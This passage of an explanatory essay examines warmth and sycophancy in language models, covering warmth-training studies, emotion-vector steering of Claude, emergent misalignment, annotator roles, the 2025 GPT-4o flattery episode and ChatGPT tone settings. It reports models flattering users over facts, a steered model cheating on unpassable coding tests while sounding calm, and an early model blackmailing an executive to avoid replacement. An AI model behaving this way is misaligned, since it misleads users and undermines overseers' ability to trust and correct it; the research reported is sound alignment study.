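Some of Shi and colleagues' own results suggest a trade-off. In a preliminary experiment, they trained one model with a reward for empathy, a method closer to OpenAI's in 2019. The model became more empathetic, but its factual recall and honesty declined. They ran this experiment only once, so it is weak evidence. When they told GPT-4o-mini to be warm in every reply, its general knowledge score fell from 73% to 62%. An instruction to be warm about emotional matters and direct about factual ones scored best of the eight they tried, so applying warmth everywhere may be a bigger problem than warmth itself.

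The effect also varies between models. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) tested 13 small open models playing characters with different personalities. In nine of them, more agreeable characters were more sycophantic, with correlations as high as 0.87. One model showed a moderate effect in the opposite direction, and another was sycophantic 100% of the time.

### Steering a model with emotion vectors

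In the other April study, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) changed a model's internal workings without changing its training. A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, as it reads or writes text. The researchers looked for patterns in the activations of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to particular emotions.

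The researchers listed 171 emotion words and had Claude write 1,200 short stories for each, about a character who felt that emotion. The stories could not use the word or its direct synonyms. The researchers recorded the model's activations as it processed each story, averaged them for each emotion and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They also removed patterns common in emotionally neutral text. This left a direction in activation space for each emotion, which they call an emotion vector.

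The vectors respond to more than emotional vocabulary. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, reports that when a user mentioned taking Tylenol, the "afraid" vector became more active as the dose rose to dangerous levels, even though the rest of the sentence stayed the same. The researchers stress that the findings don't imply that the model feels anything.

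Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations while it writes. Steering Claude towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" increased sycophancy when users pushed it to change its answer. Steering away from them reduced sycophancy but made the replies harsher, with needless criticism or negativity.

In one test, a user says that their paintings predict disasters. Claude normally explains coincidence politely and suggests sealing a dated painting with a witness. With "loving" added at a strength of 0.1 (a tenth of the typical size of the activations), Claude called the paintings "a profound gift" and suggested painting more hopeful scenes. With "loving" subtracted at the same strength, it rejected the belief more bluntly than usual. With "calm" subtracted, it swore at the user and demanded that they see a psychiatrist immediately.

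The normal reply was the best of the four, and steering Claude to be more or less positive made the reply worse, so making Claude less positive did not simply make it more honest. Sofroniew and colleagues recommend training models to disagree honestly and warmly, as a trusted adviser would.

The same vectors had very different effects on other kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers gave Claude seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, and measured how often it cheated.

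| Vector | Cheating when strongly subtracted | Cheating when strongly added |
|---|---|---|
| "Desperate" | about 5% | about 70% |
| "Calm" | about 65% | about 10% |

Adding "calm" made Claude more sycophantic but much less likely to cheat. In a separate test, an early version of the model could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced, and adding either "happy" or "sad" made it do so less often. These mixed results suggest that positive emotion does not have one general relationship to aligned behaviour.

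The output's tone was also a poor guide to the model's behaviour. Adding "desperate" in the programming tests sometimes made the model cheat while explaining its work calmly and methodically. A classifier checking whether the text sounded positive would not have flagged these outputs.

Anthropic's training seems to have made Claude less cheerful. The "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy" vectors were more active in the finished model than in the version before assistant training, while the "playful" and "enthusiastic" vectors were less active. When a user called the model basically perfect, the earlier version denied it but said it was flattered. The finished version also disagreed, and said such praise made it "a bit uncomfortable". Sofroniew and colleagues think this may reflect training against both gushing agreement and hostility.

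Steering is an artificial intervention, so training a model towards a happier tone may not have the same effect as adding a vector. The study also covers only one company's model, and *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that steering results can differ considerably between models. In Google's Gemma, the vectors for agreeing with false facts and with opinions were almost interchangeable. In Llama, the opinion vector changed agreement with opinions by 59 percentage points, but the fact vector changed it by only 19.

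### When narrow training spreads

Researchers have found similar vectors for whole characters. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) describes 2025 work by Chen and colleagues, who extracted "persona vectors" for traits including sycophancy and used them to monitor and change how strongly a model displays each trait. The 2026 paper found that steering models towards critical roles can also reduce sycophancy, at least up to a certain steering strength. If a model represents traits as parts of a character, training it to display one trait might lead it to display others too.

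In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code, a task unrelated to cheerfulness, and found that the models also behaved badly on other subjects, for instance by expressing disturbing views. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control in which the training examples presented nearly identical code as material for a security course. Most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared, so the difference must have come from what the examples implied about the writer's intentions.

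The same paper reports that fine-tuning on four unrelated kinds of harmful data relied on a common set of directions in the model's activations, and that these directions existed before the fine-tuning. Removing them throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding them to a model that had never been fine-tuned produced misalignment rates of up to 45.4%. On this account, the fine-tuning mostly strengthens a character that the model could already imitate, roughly as OpenAI's annotators may have taught GPT-2 to write happy sentences more often.

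It is not yet clear how general that explanation is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that researchers still disagree about why the effects of narrow training spread so widely. It also cites evidence that the measured rate of misalignment changes substantially when a different judge or threshold scores the same outputs, and that the usual measure can confuse misalignment with a general loss of ability. To separate the two, it pairs each harmful dataset with a matched harmless one, a comparison similar to the one Shi and colleagues wanted for warmth.

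Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the spread was also uneven across test questions, and that activations recorded before the harmful training could partly predict which questions it would affect. A developer might eventually be able to use such predictions to decide what to test before training a model towards a new tone.

Warmth training is much milder than this. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models refused harmful requests as often as before, so the effects of training on friendly replies did not spread to all of their behaviour. The training mainly affected how the models answered factual questions, especially when a correct answer meant contradicting the user. This is roughly what one would expect if the models had learned to imitate a person who wants to be liked. The habit of mentioning goblins in OpenAI's models also spread beyond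 the personality whose reward had encouraged it, but it remained stylistic.

If the character implied by the training examples determines which traits generalise, the choice of examples matters more than the amount of warmth. A dataset in which every reply is warm suggests a character who is warm about everything, including the user's mistakes. Ibrahim and colleagues propose adding examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the responses of skilled therapists, but they leave open whether this would preserve both warmth and honesty.

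Shi and colleagues came close to testing the idea. They built a dataset of 4,803 examples suited to the tasks in their tests, and had GPT-4o answer every prompt in two ways. In one version, all the replies were warm. In the other, the tone varied by task, with direct replies about mathematics, logic and law, firm replies when correcting a user, professional replies about medicine and safety, and warm replies only for emotional support. They then used 125 questions to test whether a model contradicts its stated beliefs under pressure.

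| Model | Honesty before training | After uniformly warm replies | After replies with a varied tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8b | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen3-8B | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 55% | 62% |

Uniform warmth reduced honesty in all three models, even though this dataset was designed to avoid the mismatch that Shi and colleagues blame for the earlier losses. Varying the tone recovered some or all of the loss, although a gap as small as DeepSeek's could easily be due to chance with so few questions. However, most of the automatic judges rated the uniformly warm models most empathetic.

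## Designers, annotators and written specifications as deciders

Shi and colleagues decided for themselves which tone suited which task when they built their dataset of warm, firm and direct replies. Somebody has to make such decisions whenever a developer trains a model on preferences, and it is often unclear whether that is the researchers who write the instructions or the annotators who apply them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to judge. They can provide evidence of a fact or of what a community thinks. Or they can hold authority, as representatives of the public, to settle how a model should behave.

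Each role calls for a different way of choosing and instructing annotators, and of checking and combining their answers. The table applies Coyne's recommendations to OpenAI's happy stories, using invented questions.

| Role | Whom to choose | What to ask | How to check | How to combine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | People whose picks match the researchers' | "Which one would the researchers call happiest?" | Compare with the researchers' own picks | Majority, treating the rest as noise |
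| Evidence of a fact | Careful readers | "In which one is Tom happiest?" | Measure agreement | Usually majority |
| Evidence of opinion | A representative sample, or people who know readers well | "Which one would most readers find happiest?" | Not by agreement or the researchers' picks | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative sample of the public | "Which one should the model write?" | Not by agreement or the researchers' picks | A fair rule, often majority |

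OpenAI's actual instruction, to choose "the most positive and happy continuation", would fit any row of the table. Coyne argues that annotators given so little guidance have to guess their role. The reward model then learns from a mixture of personal votes, judgements of fact and attempts to match the designers.

### Extending the researchers' judgement

Annotators in this role should answer as the designers would, and designers can overrule answers they think are wrong. Coyne puts the 2019 experiment in this category because Ziegler and colleagues taught the task partly through examples they had labelled themselves. Scale also sometimes checked annotators' answers against the researchers'. On this view, the researchers did not need to defend the rule against offensive content as an interpretation of "happy", because the rule expressed what they wanted.

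OpenAI stated the same aim openly when it trained GPT-3 to follow instructions, producing InstructGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) write that they were aligning the model to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They wrote the annotators' instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They also acknowledge other influences, including the annotators and the customers whose requests made up much of the training data. Those customers mostly came from a waiting list that had started with OpenAI employees.

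OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for the project through Scale and Upwork, a freelance platform. Candidates had to flag sensitive text, rank model outputs and write replies to delicate requests. The researchers sought roughly 75% agreement with their own answers on flagging and ranking, and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the written replies. Nineteen annotators answered an anonymous survey. Of those who responded, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, about three-quarters were under 35, and nearly 90% had a degree.

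The researchers' instructions mattered as much as their choice of annotators. They told annotators to put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about". An annotator could therefore have ranked the same two replies in opposite orders at different stages without changing their values. The researchers also asked annotators to reward humility, and suspect this made the model hedge too much. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that nobody could predict this accurately.

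Parts of the project fit the extension role badly. Candidates had to say which cultural groups' sensitive speech they could recognise, which is only useful if they know things the researchers don't. Coyne counts this as a minor inconsistency. In borderline cases, the instructions also asked annotators which reply they would rather receive from a customer assistant, so their own taste counted too. Coyne thinks annotators were probably unsure whose standards to apply. All 19 survey respondents agreed that the instructions made their task clear, but this is only weak evidence against him, since each could feel sure of the task and still understand it differently from the others.

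### Providing evidence

Anthropic gave its annotators more freedom, at least in principle. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) say they did not aim to define "helpful" and "harmless" and mostly let crowdworkers interpret the words "as they see fit". They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would work about as well as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. Coyne takes this to mean that the annotators were providing evidence. Designers who treat annotators' answers as evidence have a reason to believe them, even if the designers would have answered differently.

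Anthropic recruited US-based workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and at an early stage about 20 of them had produced roughly 80% of the data. The researchers kept those who wrote sophisticated and varied conversations, guessing that good writers would also be good judges, and did not filter anyone by agreement. They later hired people on Upwork too. Of 28 regular workers who answered a survey, 19 were white, 23 were aged between 25 and 44, and 20 had a degree.

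These workers also had less freedom than "as they see fit" suggests. Anthropic's longer instructions told them that the AI should always be "polite" and "friendly", and included assessments of sample replies. One sample reply to a question about introducing a dog to a cat says that the pets sound really cute and asks for a description. It is assessed as friendly but unhelpful. The researchers also discussed difficult cases with their regular workers on Slack. Coyne objects that this diluted the workers' judgement with the designers' own, though he accepts that it may have been necessary.

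People's preferences are useful evidence only about things they can judge. The researchers told workers that "lying isn't helpful", but the workers often preferred replies with broken web links. Their preferences may have been good evidence of whether a reply sounded friendly but much poorer evidence of whether it was true.

The same limit applies to the happy stories. Any careful reader can report from the text whether Tom is grinning in continuation A of the ferry story, but a handful of careful readers could easily be wrong about whether the public would find A happy. Designers who want to know what the public thinks should record that 60% of people chose A, not only that A won. In the simple questionnaire, Mohammad tells respondents to give the answer that most people would agree with, which is close to what Coyne recommends.

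### Holding authority

When annotators serve as an authority, their decisions give designers a reason to act, whereas evidence would give them a reason to believe something. The decisions count because of who made them, not because they are correct. A lone annotator has no such authority, but Coyne suggests that a group could acquire it, as a sort of "mini-legislature", if its members were a random or representative sample of the population and the designers agreed to accept its decisions. The designers would still set up the process, but Coyne points out that governments also create independent agencies and then do not interfere with them.

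OpenAI would ask a random sample of the public which ending the model should write for the ferry story. If 60% chose the ending with the grinning arsonist, the researchers would have to accept it. They would also have to let the panel decide the rule about explicit text instead of putting it in the instructions. Scale's freelancers, OpenAI's 40 contractors and Anthropic's crowdworkers had no comparable claim to represent anyone.

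Coyne's examples of this role include "jury learning", which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022. Their method models every annotator in a dataset and lets whoever runs the system choose which groups should decide, and in what proportions. This can give weight to a minority that the majority would outvote. However, the person who picks the jury keeps much of the power, so it is doubtful that the jurors have real authority over the designers.

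A developer cannot use the same annotators both to claim the public's authority and to extend its own judgement. Annotators who represent the public must be free to disagree with the designers, but designers who want to extend their own judgement select, train or overrule annotators to prevent disagreement. Suppose a panel of 100 readers represents the public, and 60 prefer A while 40 prefer B. The researchers prefer B. If they test the panel against their own picks and drop 45 of the people who prefer A, B wins with 73% of the remaining votes, and the researchers' choice looks like the public's.

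Coyne calls it misattribution when a developer's public account of its process does not match how the process works. It especially concerns him because it can shift responsibility. If a cheerful model misleads somebody, the company could say the public chose the tone, although the company itself wrote the instructions and removed annotators who disagreed. Coyne compares this to what Rubel, Castro and Pham call "agency laundering". The phrase "human preferences" in the title of OpenAI's 2019 paper is arguably a very mild case, but the paper includes the instructions, so readers can see how much the researchers decided.

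Some combinations of roles work. If the designers want stories that ordinary readers find happy, extending their judgement means finding out what readers think. They should then choose annotators whose labels are good evidence of readers' opinions, not annotators who agree with the designers. This is probably close to what OpenAI wanted in 2019, apart from the rule on offensive content.

### When disagreement is a mistake

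The right role for annotators depends largely on what makes an answer correct, which Coyne calls "effectively a metaethical question". Metaethics asks whether there are moral facts and, if so, what kind. Coyne distinguishes standards that hold whatever anyone believes, such as whether a dose is toxic, from standards that a community creates, such as whether a word is offensive. Annotators can provide evidence about both. But reasonable people keep disagreeing on some questions that neither kind of standard settles. Coyne thinks annotators then have nothing to provide evidence about, so either the designers or representatives must decide.

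The meaning of a majority vote depends on whether the question has a correct answer. Suppose there is a correct answer to whether A or B is the happier ending, and each annotator independently has a 60% chance of finding it. A majority of three annotators is then right about 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 is right about 98% of the time, an effect described by Condorcet's jury theorem. If each annotator's chance is only 40%, the majority of 101 is wrong about 98% of the time. If there is no correct answer, the theorem does not apply, and a 60–40 split shows only how many people preferred each ending. Independence is also doubtful when annotators have studied the same examples or read the same Slack messages, because they are likely to make the same mistakes.

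A moral realist, who believes in moral facts that do not depend on anyone's opinion, could say that an ending that leaves an arsonist content is not truly happy, so the 60% who chose A were mistaken. Someone who thinks that people create moral standards could reply that the two groups want different things from a story. If so, more careful annotators would not resolve the disagreement, and the remaining task would be to find a fair way to choose.

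Metaethics settles less than this suggests, though. A realist may be sure that there is a right answer but not sure who has it, and may prefer a fair vote to a ruling by the most confident person. Coyne himself recommends that representatives decide whether a model should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer, even though who won is a plain fact. Someone who denies that there are moral facts can still say that an annotator who misread the story made a mistake.

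Much of the disagreement about "more positive" is about the meaning of words rather than morality. English speakers determine what "happy" means by how they use it, so a survey of readers can provide good evidence of which ending counts as happy, but not of whether a model ought to write happier endings.

### Moving the decision into a text

Developers can also write the criteria down and have a model apply them. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) did this for harmlessness in *Constitutional AI*. They first trained an assistant on human judgements of helpfulness alone. A language model then judged outputs against written principles, replacing crowdworkers' judgements of harm. Coyne reports that AI feedback is much cheaper than human feedback and performed about as well or better in early studies.

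Coyne argues that this method mixes the roles. By choosing fairly specific principles, the designers extend their own judgement. But the model interprets those principles using what it learned in pretraining about how people use words. If the principle were "choose the more positive ending", the weight given to Tom's mood or to the events would depend on the writing of millions of people who never agreed to decide anything. Their writing might reflect community standards, independent moral thinking or a mixture, and he does not claim to know which.

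A written specification has advantages over annotators' private understanding. Outsiders can read it if the developer publishes it, and a model can apply it to far more cases than 40 contractors could. But good wording does not guarantee good judgements. For example, Gemma's preferences still favoured sycophancy when the model followed Anthropic's constitution.

### What the written rules say about tone

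In 2022, Anthropic and OpenAI already included rules about tone in their written instructions to annotators. Anthropic made warmth depend on the request, recommending empathy for somebody in a difficult personal situation and a concise answer for somebody with a practical question. It also compared a helpful AI to a friend or an expert. OpenAI asked for "kindness, respect and consideration", but listed this under harmlessness rather than helpfulness.

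Both companies also made clear that the model should tell users unwelcome truths. Anthropic suggested asking the model why it is important to include machine screws when cooking pasta, and wanted it to learn "to contradict you". OpenAI's example was a question about why Hillary Clinton went to jail, to which a truthful reply should reject the premise rather than say the reason is unclear. In both cases, an annotator who chose the most positive reply could easily have favoured one that went along with the user.

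OpenAI later added a specific rule against flattery. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Don't be sycophantic" among the rules in the version that OpenAI published in early 2025. The list places this rule at the user level, like the rule against lying, so it is a default that users can change. The Decoder, a technology news site, quotes OpenAI's hope that its models would behave like "a firm sounding board" instead of "a sponge that doles out praise". Anthropic's constitution also discourages sycophancy, so both companies reject praise for its own sake, however positive it sounds.

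These rules suit an assistant much better than "more positive". For the biopsy question, they clearly favour the kind reply over the cheerful one. But "firm" and "friendly" leave a lot to interpretation, and the model's behaviour still depends on the judgements used in training. OpenAI had already published its rule against sycophancy when a GPT-4o update became known for flattering users later in 2025.

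### The case for developer control

Developers know things about their models that most people would not think to ask about. For example, a panel of users might vote for a warmer assistant without realising that training for warmth can increase factual errors. A small team can also keep its rules consistent, whereas a large panel could easily ask for constant encouragement and complete frankness without noticing the conflict. Ouyang and colleagues kept their group of contractors small partly so that they could communicate closely with its members.

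Coyne also argues from responsibility. The developer remains fully responsible for the result if annotators merely extend the designers' judgement, whereas if annotators provide evidence or hold authority, the developer has some excuse for not interfering, and possibly nobody will answer for the harm. Companies also have a reputation to protect and perhaps an interest in free speech. Coyne therefore thinks developers may decide for themselves between an excited and a neutral tone. He argues that no tone is objectively correct and that other people have no standing in the matter, although annotators may know more about what customers like.

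That seems right for a program that writes stories. It is less convincing for an assistant, since Ibrahim and colleagues found that warmth training reduced accuracy, especially with sad users. A company that chooses a warmer tone may therefore be choosing to give some people worse medical information. Those people have a reasonable claim to a say, even though the company owns the model.

### The case against it

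The people who write these rules are not elected. Coyne warns that the extension role can be elitist and paternalistic, since it leaves decisions to "an arbitrary few". Ouyang and colleagues note that offering a model only through the developer's own service lets the developer monitor misuse and restrict harmful applications, but also centralises power, because the developer decides what to allow. Developer control is attractive because it is consistent, but that consistency also means that one company's poor judgement about tone can affect all of its users.

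Commercial interests may conflict with users' interests too. Ouyang and colleagues imagine a customer who builds a product on OpenAI's model and wants people to spend as much time on it as possible, which those people may not want. A developer that earns more when people use its assistant more has a similar incentive, and agreeable replies may well keep people talking. Neither company's written rules endorse this, but the people who interpret and enforce each company's rules work for that company.

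Publishing the rules helps to some extent. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec exists partly because control of AI should not be "concentrated in the hands of a few". Anyone can now compare the company's promises with its models' behaviour, which strengthens the argument from responsibility. But publication alone does not give anyone outside OpenAI the power to change the rules.

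Coyne recommends dividing annotation into separate qualities and choosing a suitable role for each. For the biopsy reply, doctors could provide evidence on the medicine and patients on which wording sounds kind, while the developer could choose the general style. Somebody would still have to decide how much each quality should count, and Coyne accepts that this question raises the choice between the three roles again. The decision is easy when a cheerful reply would hide a diagnosis, but harder when a frightened patient asks not to hear the survival figures, because withholding them may respect the patient's wishes.

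## Users as deciders through ratings and tone settings

A patient who asks not to hear survival figures sets the criterion for one conversation. Users can have a more lasting influence if a company trains on their ratings of replies, which changes the model for everyone, or lets them adjust the tone of their own assistant, which affects only them. OpenAI's use of ratings in ChatGPT went badly wrong in April 2025, and the company has since given users much more control over tone.

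OpenAI's annotators in 2019 applied somebody else's criterion, whereas a user who presses the thumbs-up button reports their own reaction. Because the button comes without instructions, a thumbs-up might mean that the answer was correct, that it came quickly or that it was nice to read.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then its most widely used model, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. It published a brief explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May.

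The updated model flattered people, but OpenAI says it also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Much of this sycophancy is not positive in tone. A test for excessive cheerfulness would not detect a model that joins in a user's anger at his sister, for example.

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on several reward signals, which cover whether replies are correct, helpful, safe, in line with the Model Spec and liked by users. The weight given to each signal shapes how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

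An invented example shows how harmless changes can combine this way. Suppose somebody asks about a weak business plan, and the model could give a frank reply or a flattering one. The frank reply scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on a signal based on user ratings, while the flattering reply scores 5 on the main signal and 9 on the ratings signal.

| Reward used in training | Frank reply | Flattering reply |
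|---|---|---|
| Main signal only | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| Main signal at 80% weight | 6.4 | 4.0 |
| Main signal, plus ratings at 50% weight | 10.0 | 9.5 |
| Main signal at 80%, plus ratings at 50% | 8.4 | 8.5 |

The frank reply still scores higher with either change alone, but together the changes make training favour flattery. A developer who tested them separately would therefore approve both. OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment". It is plausible but unconfirmed, because OpenAI's posts don't give the real weights or describe a run with the ratings removed.

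Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good. So did its A/B test, which tracked ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small number of users. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, although they did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its changed tone and style. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk and the Model Spec discouraged it. OpenAI released the update, choosing the users' approval over the testers' unease.

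The A/B test was a weak check because it measured the same kind of approval that the new reward signal had trained the model to win. The 2019 evaluation of the happy stories had the same weakness. An expert tester who thinks something is wrong with a reply is at least using a different standard.

OpenAI promised to treat personality and other behavioural problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B results look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and add an optional early phase in which volunteers could try a model. In its first post, the company said it would revise its use of feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". These changes leave users' ratings in training but give OpenAI's staff more room to overrule them.

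### How people rate agreement

We cannot tell from one bad update whether users generally reward flattery. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on this question with 2,405 people in the US. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute taken from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Participants read a reply that either approved of the poster's behaviour or agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, participants discussed a past conflict of their own with a model for eight rounds.

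The table gives the estimated effect of the sycophantic replies, in points on seven-point scales.

| What participants rated | Imagined dispute, varying the reply's style (804 people) | Imagined dispute, varying its supposed author (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
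| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants thus preferred the replies that made them less willing to make amends. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply, but only 50% did after a sycophantic one. Participants often described the model they had used as "objective" or "fair", and did so about equally often whether it was sycophantic or critical. If a user who saw the sycophantic model as fair gave it a thumbs-up, the developer would receive that rating as a sincere report of good advice.

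These effects are partly due to the comparison. In an earlier preprint of the study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that they told one model in the live chat to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. Neither model was neutral, so the gap between the groups combines the effect of approval with the effect of condemnation. The researchers left out a neutral model because people often took neutral replies as approval. Nobody had judged who was right in the participants' own conflicts, so some of the people the model encouraged may have been in the right.

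A later study, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), did include a neutral model. In one experiment, 1,099 people discussed conflicts with either that model or a sycophantic one. After one conversation, the sycophantic model had not made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The earlier result concerned willingness to apologise, so both results can be correct, but the later one suggests that ordinary agreeableness does less harm in a single conversation than the table implies.

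Cheng and colleagues also report that eleven models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This apparently means 49 percentage points, because the charts show differences from the human rate. On general requests for advice, the human rate was 39%. In a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), Meng calls sycophancy "a predictable by-product of reinforcement signals derived from user preference" but questions the study's method and interpretation. In their published response, Cheng and colleagues accept that no single human baseline is right, because people use the same assistant as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. Strangers on Reddit are a reasonable comparison for the neutral outsider. Friends might side with the user more often, or might be franker because they have to live with the consequences.

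Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of one OpenAI model: an "objective" one told to put accuracy before agreement, a mildly sycophantic one, a strongly sycophantic one, and an ordinary one with no special instructions. They challenged each version repeatedly on questions about common misconceptions. The objective version was accurate 82% of the time, the ordinary one 60% and the strongly sycophantic one 9%. They then had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of the versions, and 198 others use one for feedback on emails they had written.

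Users rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than any other version. However, they did not rate the sycophantic versions above the ordinary one, and their final emails were equally good whichever version they used. Each study had only about 50 people per version, so it could have missed a modest difference. The users also never saw the accuracy scores, and topics such as a four-day working week have no correct answer, so users may just have disliked being contradicted. If the pattern holds, a developer who follows ratings has little reason to make an ordinary model more flattering, but would lose approval by making it franker.

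### The quarrel over GPT-5's tone

On 7 August 2025, GPT-5 replaced ChatGPT's earlier models, including GPT-4o. TechRound reports that GPT-5 came with four optional personalities: Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd. The software developer Willison (2025) noted that the old models disappeared from an account as soon as GPT-5 arrived, with "no deprecation period at all".

Many users were upset about GPT-5, though not mainly about its abilities. *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) describes customers who had used their favourite models as therapists and friends. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer said that GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression, and had a "warmth and understanding that felt... human". Three months earlier, OpenAI had withdrawn a version of GPT-4o for being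 too agreeable.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised within days to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers. On 12 August he announced that all paying users had it again by default, and that OpenAI would give "plenty of notice" if it ever withdrew the model. According to heise's *GPT-5 too unfriendly*, Altman also planned to make GPT-5 seem warmer without being as "annoying" as GPT-4o, and had concluded that users should be able to customise a model's personality more.

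OpenAI then introduced styles such as Professional, Candid and Quirky in November 2025, iAfrica reports. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* reports that on 19 December, while some users were complaining about the tone of GPT-5.2, OpenAI added settings for warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headers and lists.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that feedback about GPT-4o's style and warmth had shaped the newer models and the new controls, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That percentage somewhat understates users' attachment, since OpenAI had restored the model only for paying users. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users as early as April 2025, so 0.1% could easily be hundreds of thousands of people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune* that users were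 protesting again, partly because they found the newer model cold. OpenAI still retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but its help page, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, says developers can still use the model through the API.

The controls were still available in September 2026. OpenAI's help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT* says that users can turn warmth and enthusiasm up or down, and that their choices carry over to new chats and work alongside a chosen personality and any written instructions. Coursera's *What Is a ChatGPT Personality?* lists a default personality and seven alternatives, including Professional and Friendly.

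### The case for letting users choose

Tone is largely a matter of taste, which varies between people. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI argued that "a single default can't capture every preference" among so many people and cultures. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging model, without labels and in random order. When asked which they would most want to continue with, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one. If a developer gave everyone that model, nearly half would get one they had not picked.

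Personal settings also avoid the voting problems of pooled ratings. In the ferry example, the group that judged by Tom's mood and the group that judged by the events could each have a model that wrote the ending they preferred. Nobody would need a fair rule for combining their views, and a minority who find exclamation marks tiresome would not have to read them just because most people like them.

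A tone setting might express a more considered preference than a rating. Users press thumbs-up just after reading a reply, when a compliment is fresh, but they can choose a setting before they ask anything. A novelist might want a blunt assistant in general and still enjoy each piece of praise. If OpenAI trained on her ratings, it would learn that she enjoys praise, but her choice of setting would show that she wants bluntness.

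### Where the case weakens

People may not choose what they say they want. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more than any other value when asked what they expected of AI. Yet most participants in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues picked the sycophantic model, and they tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who picked the challenging model were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. These choices may be well considered, since somebody can reasonably want company more than advice. But a person who mistakes a model's approval for objectivity, as many of Cheng and colleagues' participants did, cannot easily choose between the two.

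Waiting longer before asking people what they want does not fully solve this. Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,364 people either use one of the three models every other day for three weeks or use none. Users of the sycophantic model felt more and more understood by it, so it could well have also scored better on a measure of long-term satisfaction like the one OpenAI promised. They were also less satisfied with their real social lives than users of the neutral model, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. That difference is small, comes from an exploratory measure, and was not accompanied by less time spent with other people. Still, users would be unlikely to trace this drawback back to their chatbot, and so unlikely to consider it when choosing a setting.

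Users in distress raise a different difficulty, because a lasting setting applies to conversations they did not have in mind when they chose it. Someone may turn up the warmth while preparing for a job interview and still have it on months later when asking about chest pains or a desire to disappear. Warmth training increased errors most when users were sad or mistaken. But a cold reply could drive away someone who has nobody else to talk to, and the Reddit user who credited GPT-4o with helping them through depression may have been right. The experiments provide little evidence on this, partly because Cheng and colleagues chose fairly minor conflicts to avoid upsetting participants.

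A user's choice of setting can affect people who did not choose it. When a model persuades a man that he owes his sister no apology, this harms her as well as him. This is the strongest reason to limit user choice, because a user's personal taste can only justify effects on that user. The reason applies much less to a friendly manner than to approval of the user's conduct.

### Telling tone from agreement

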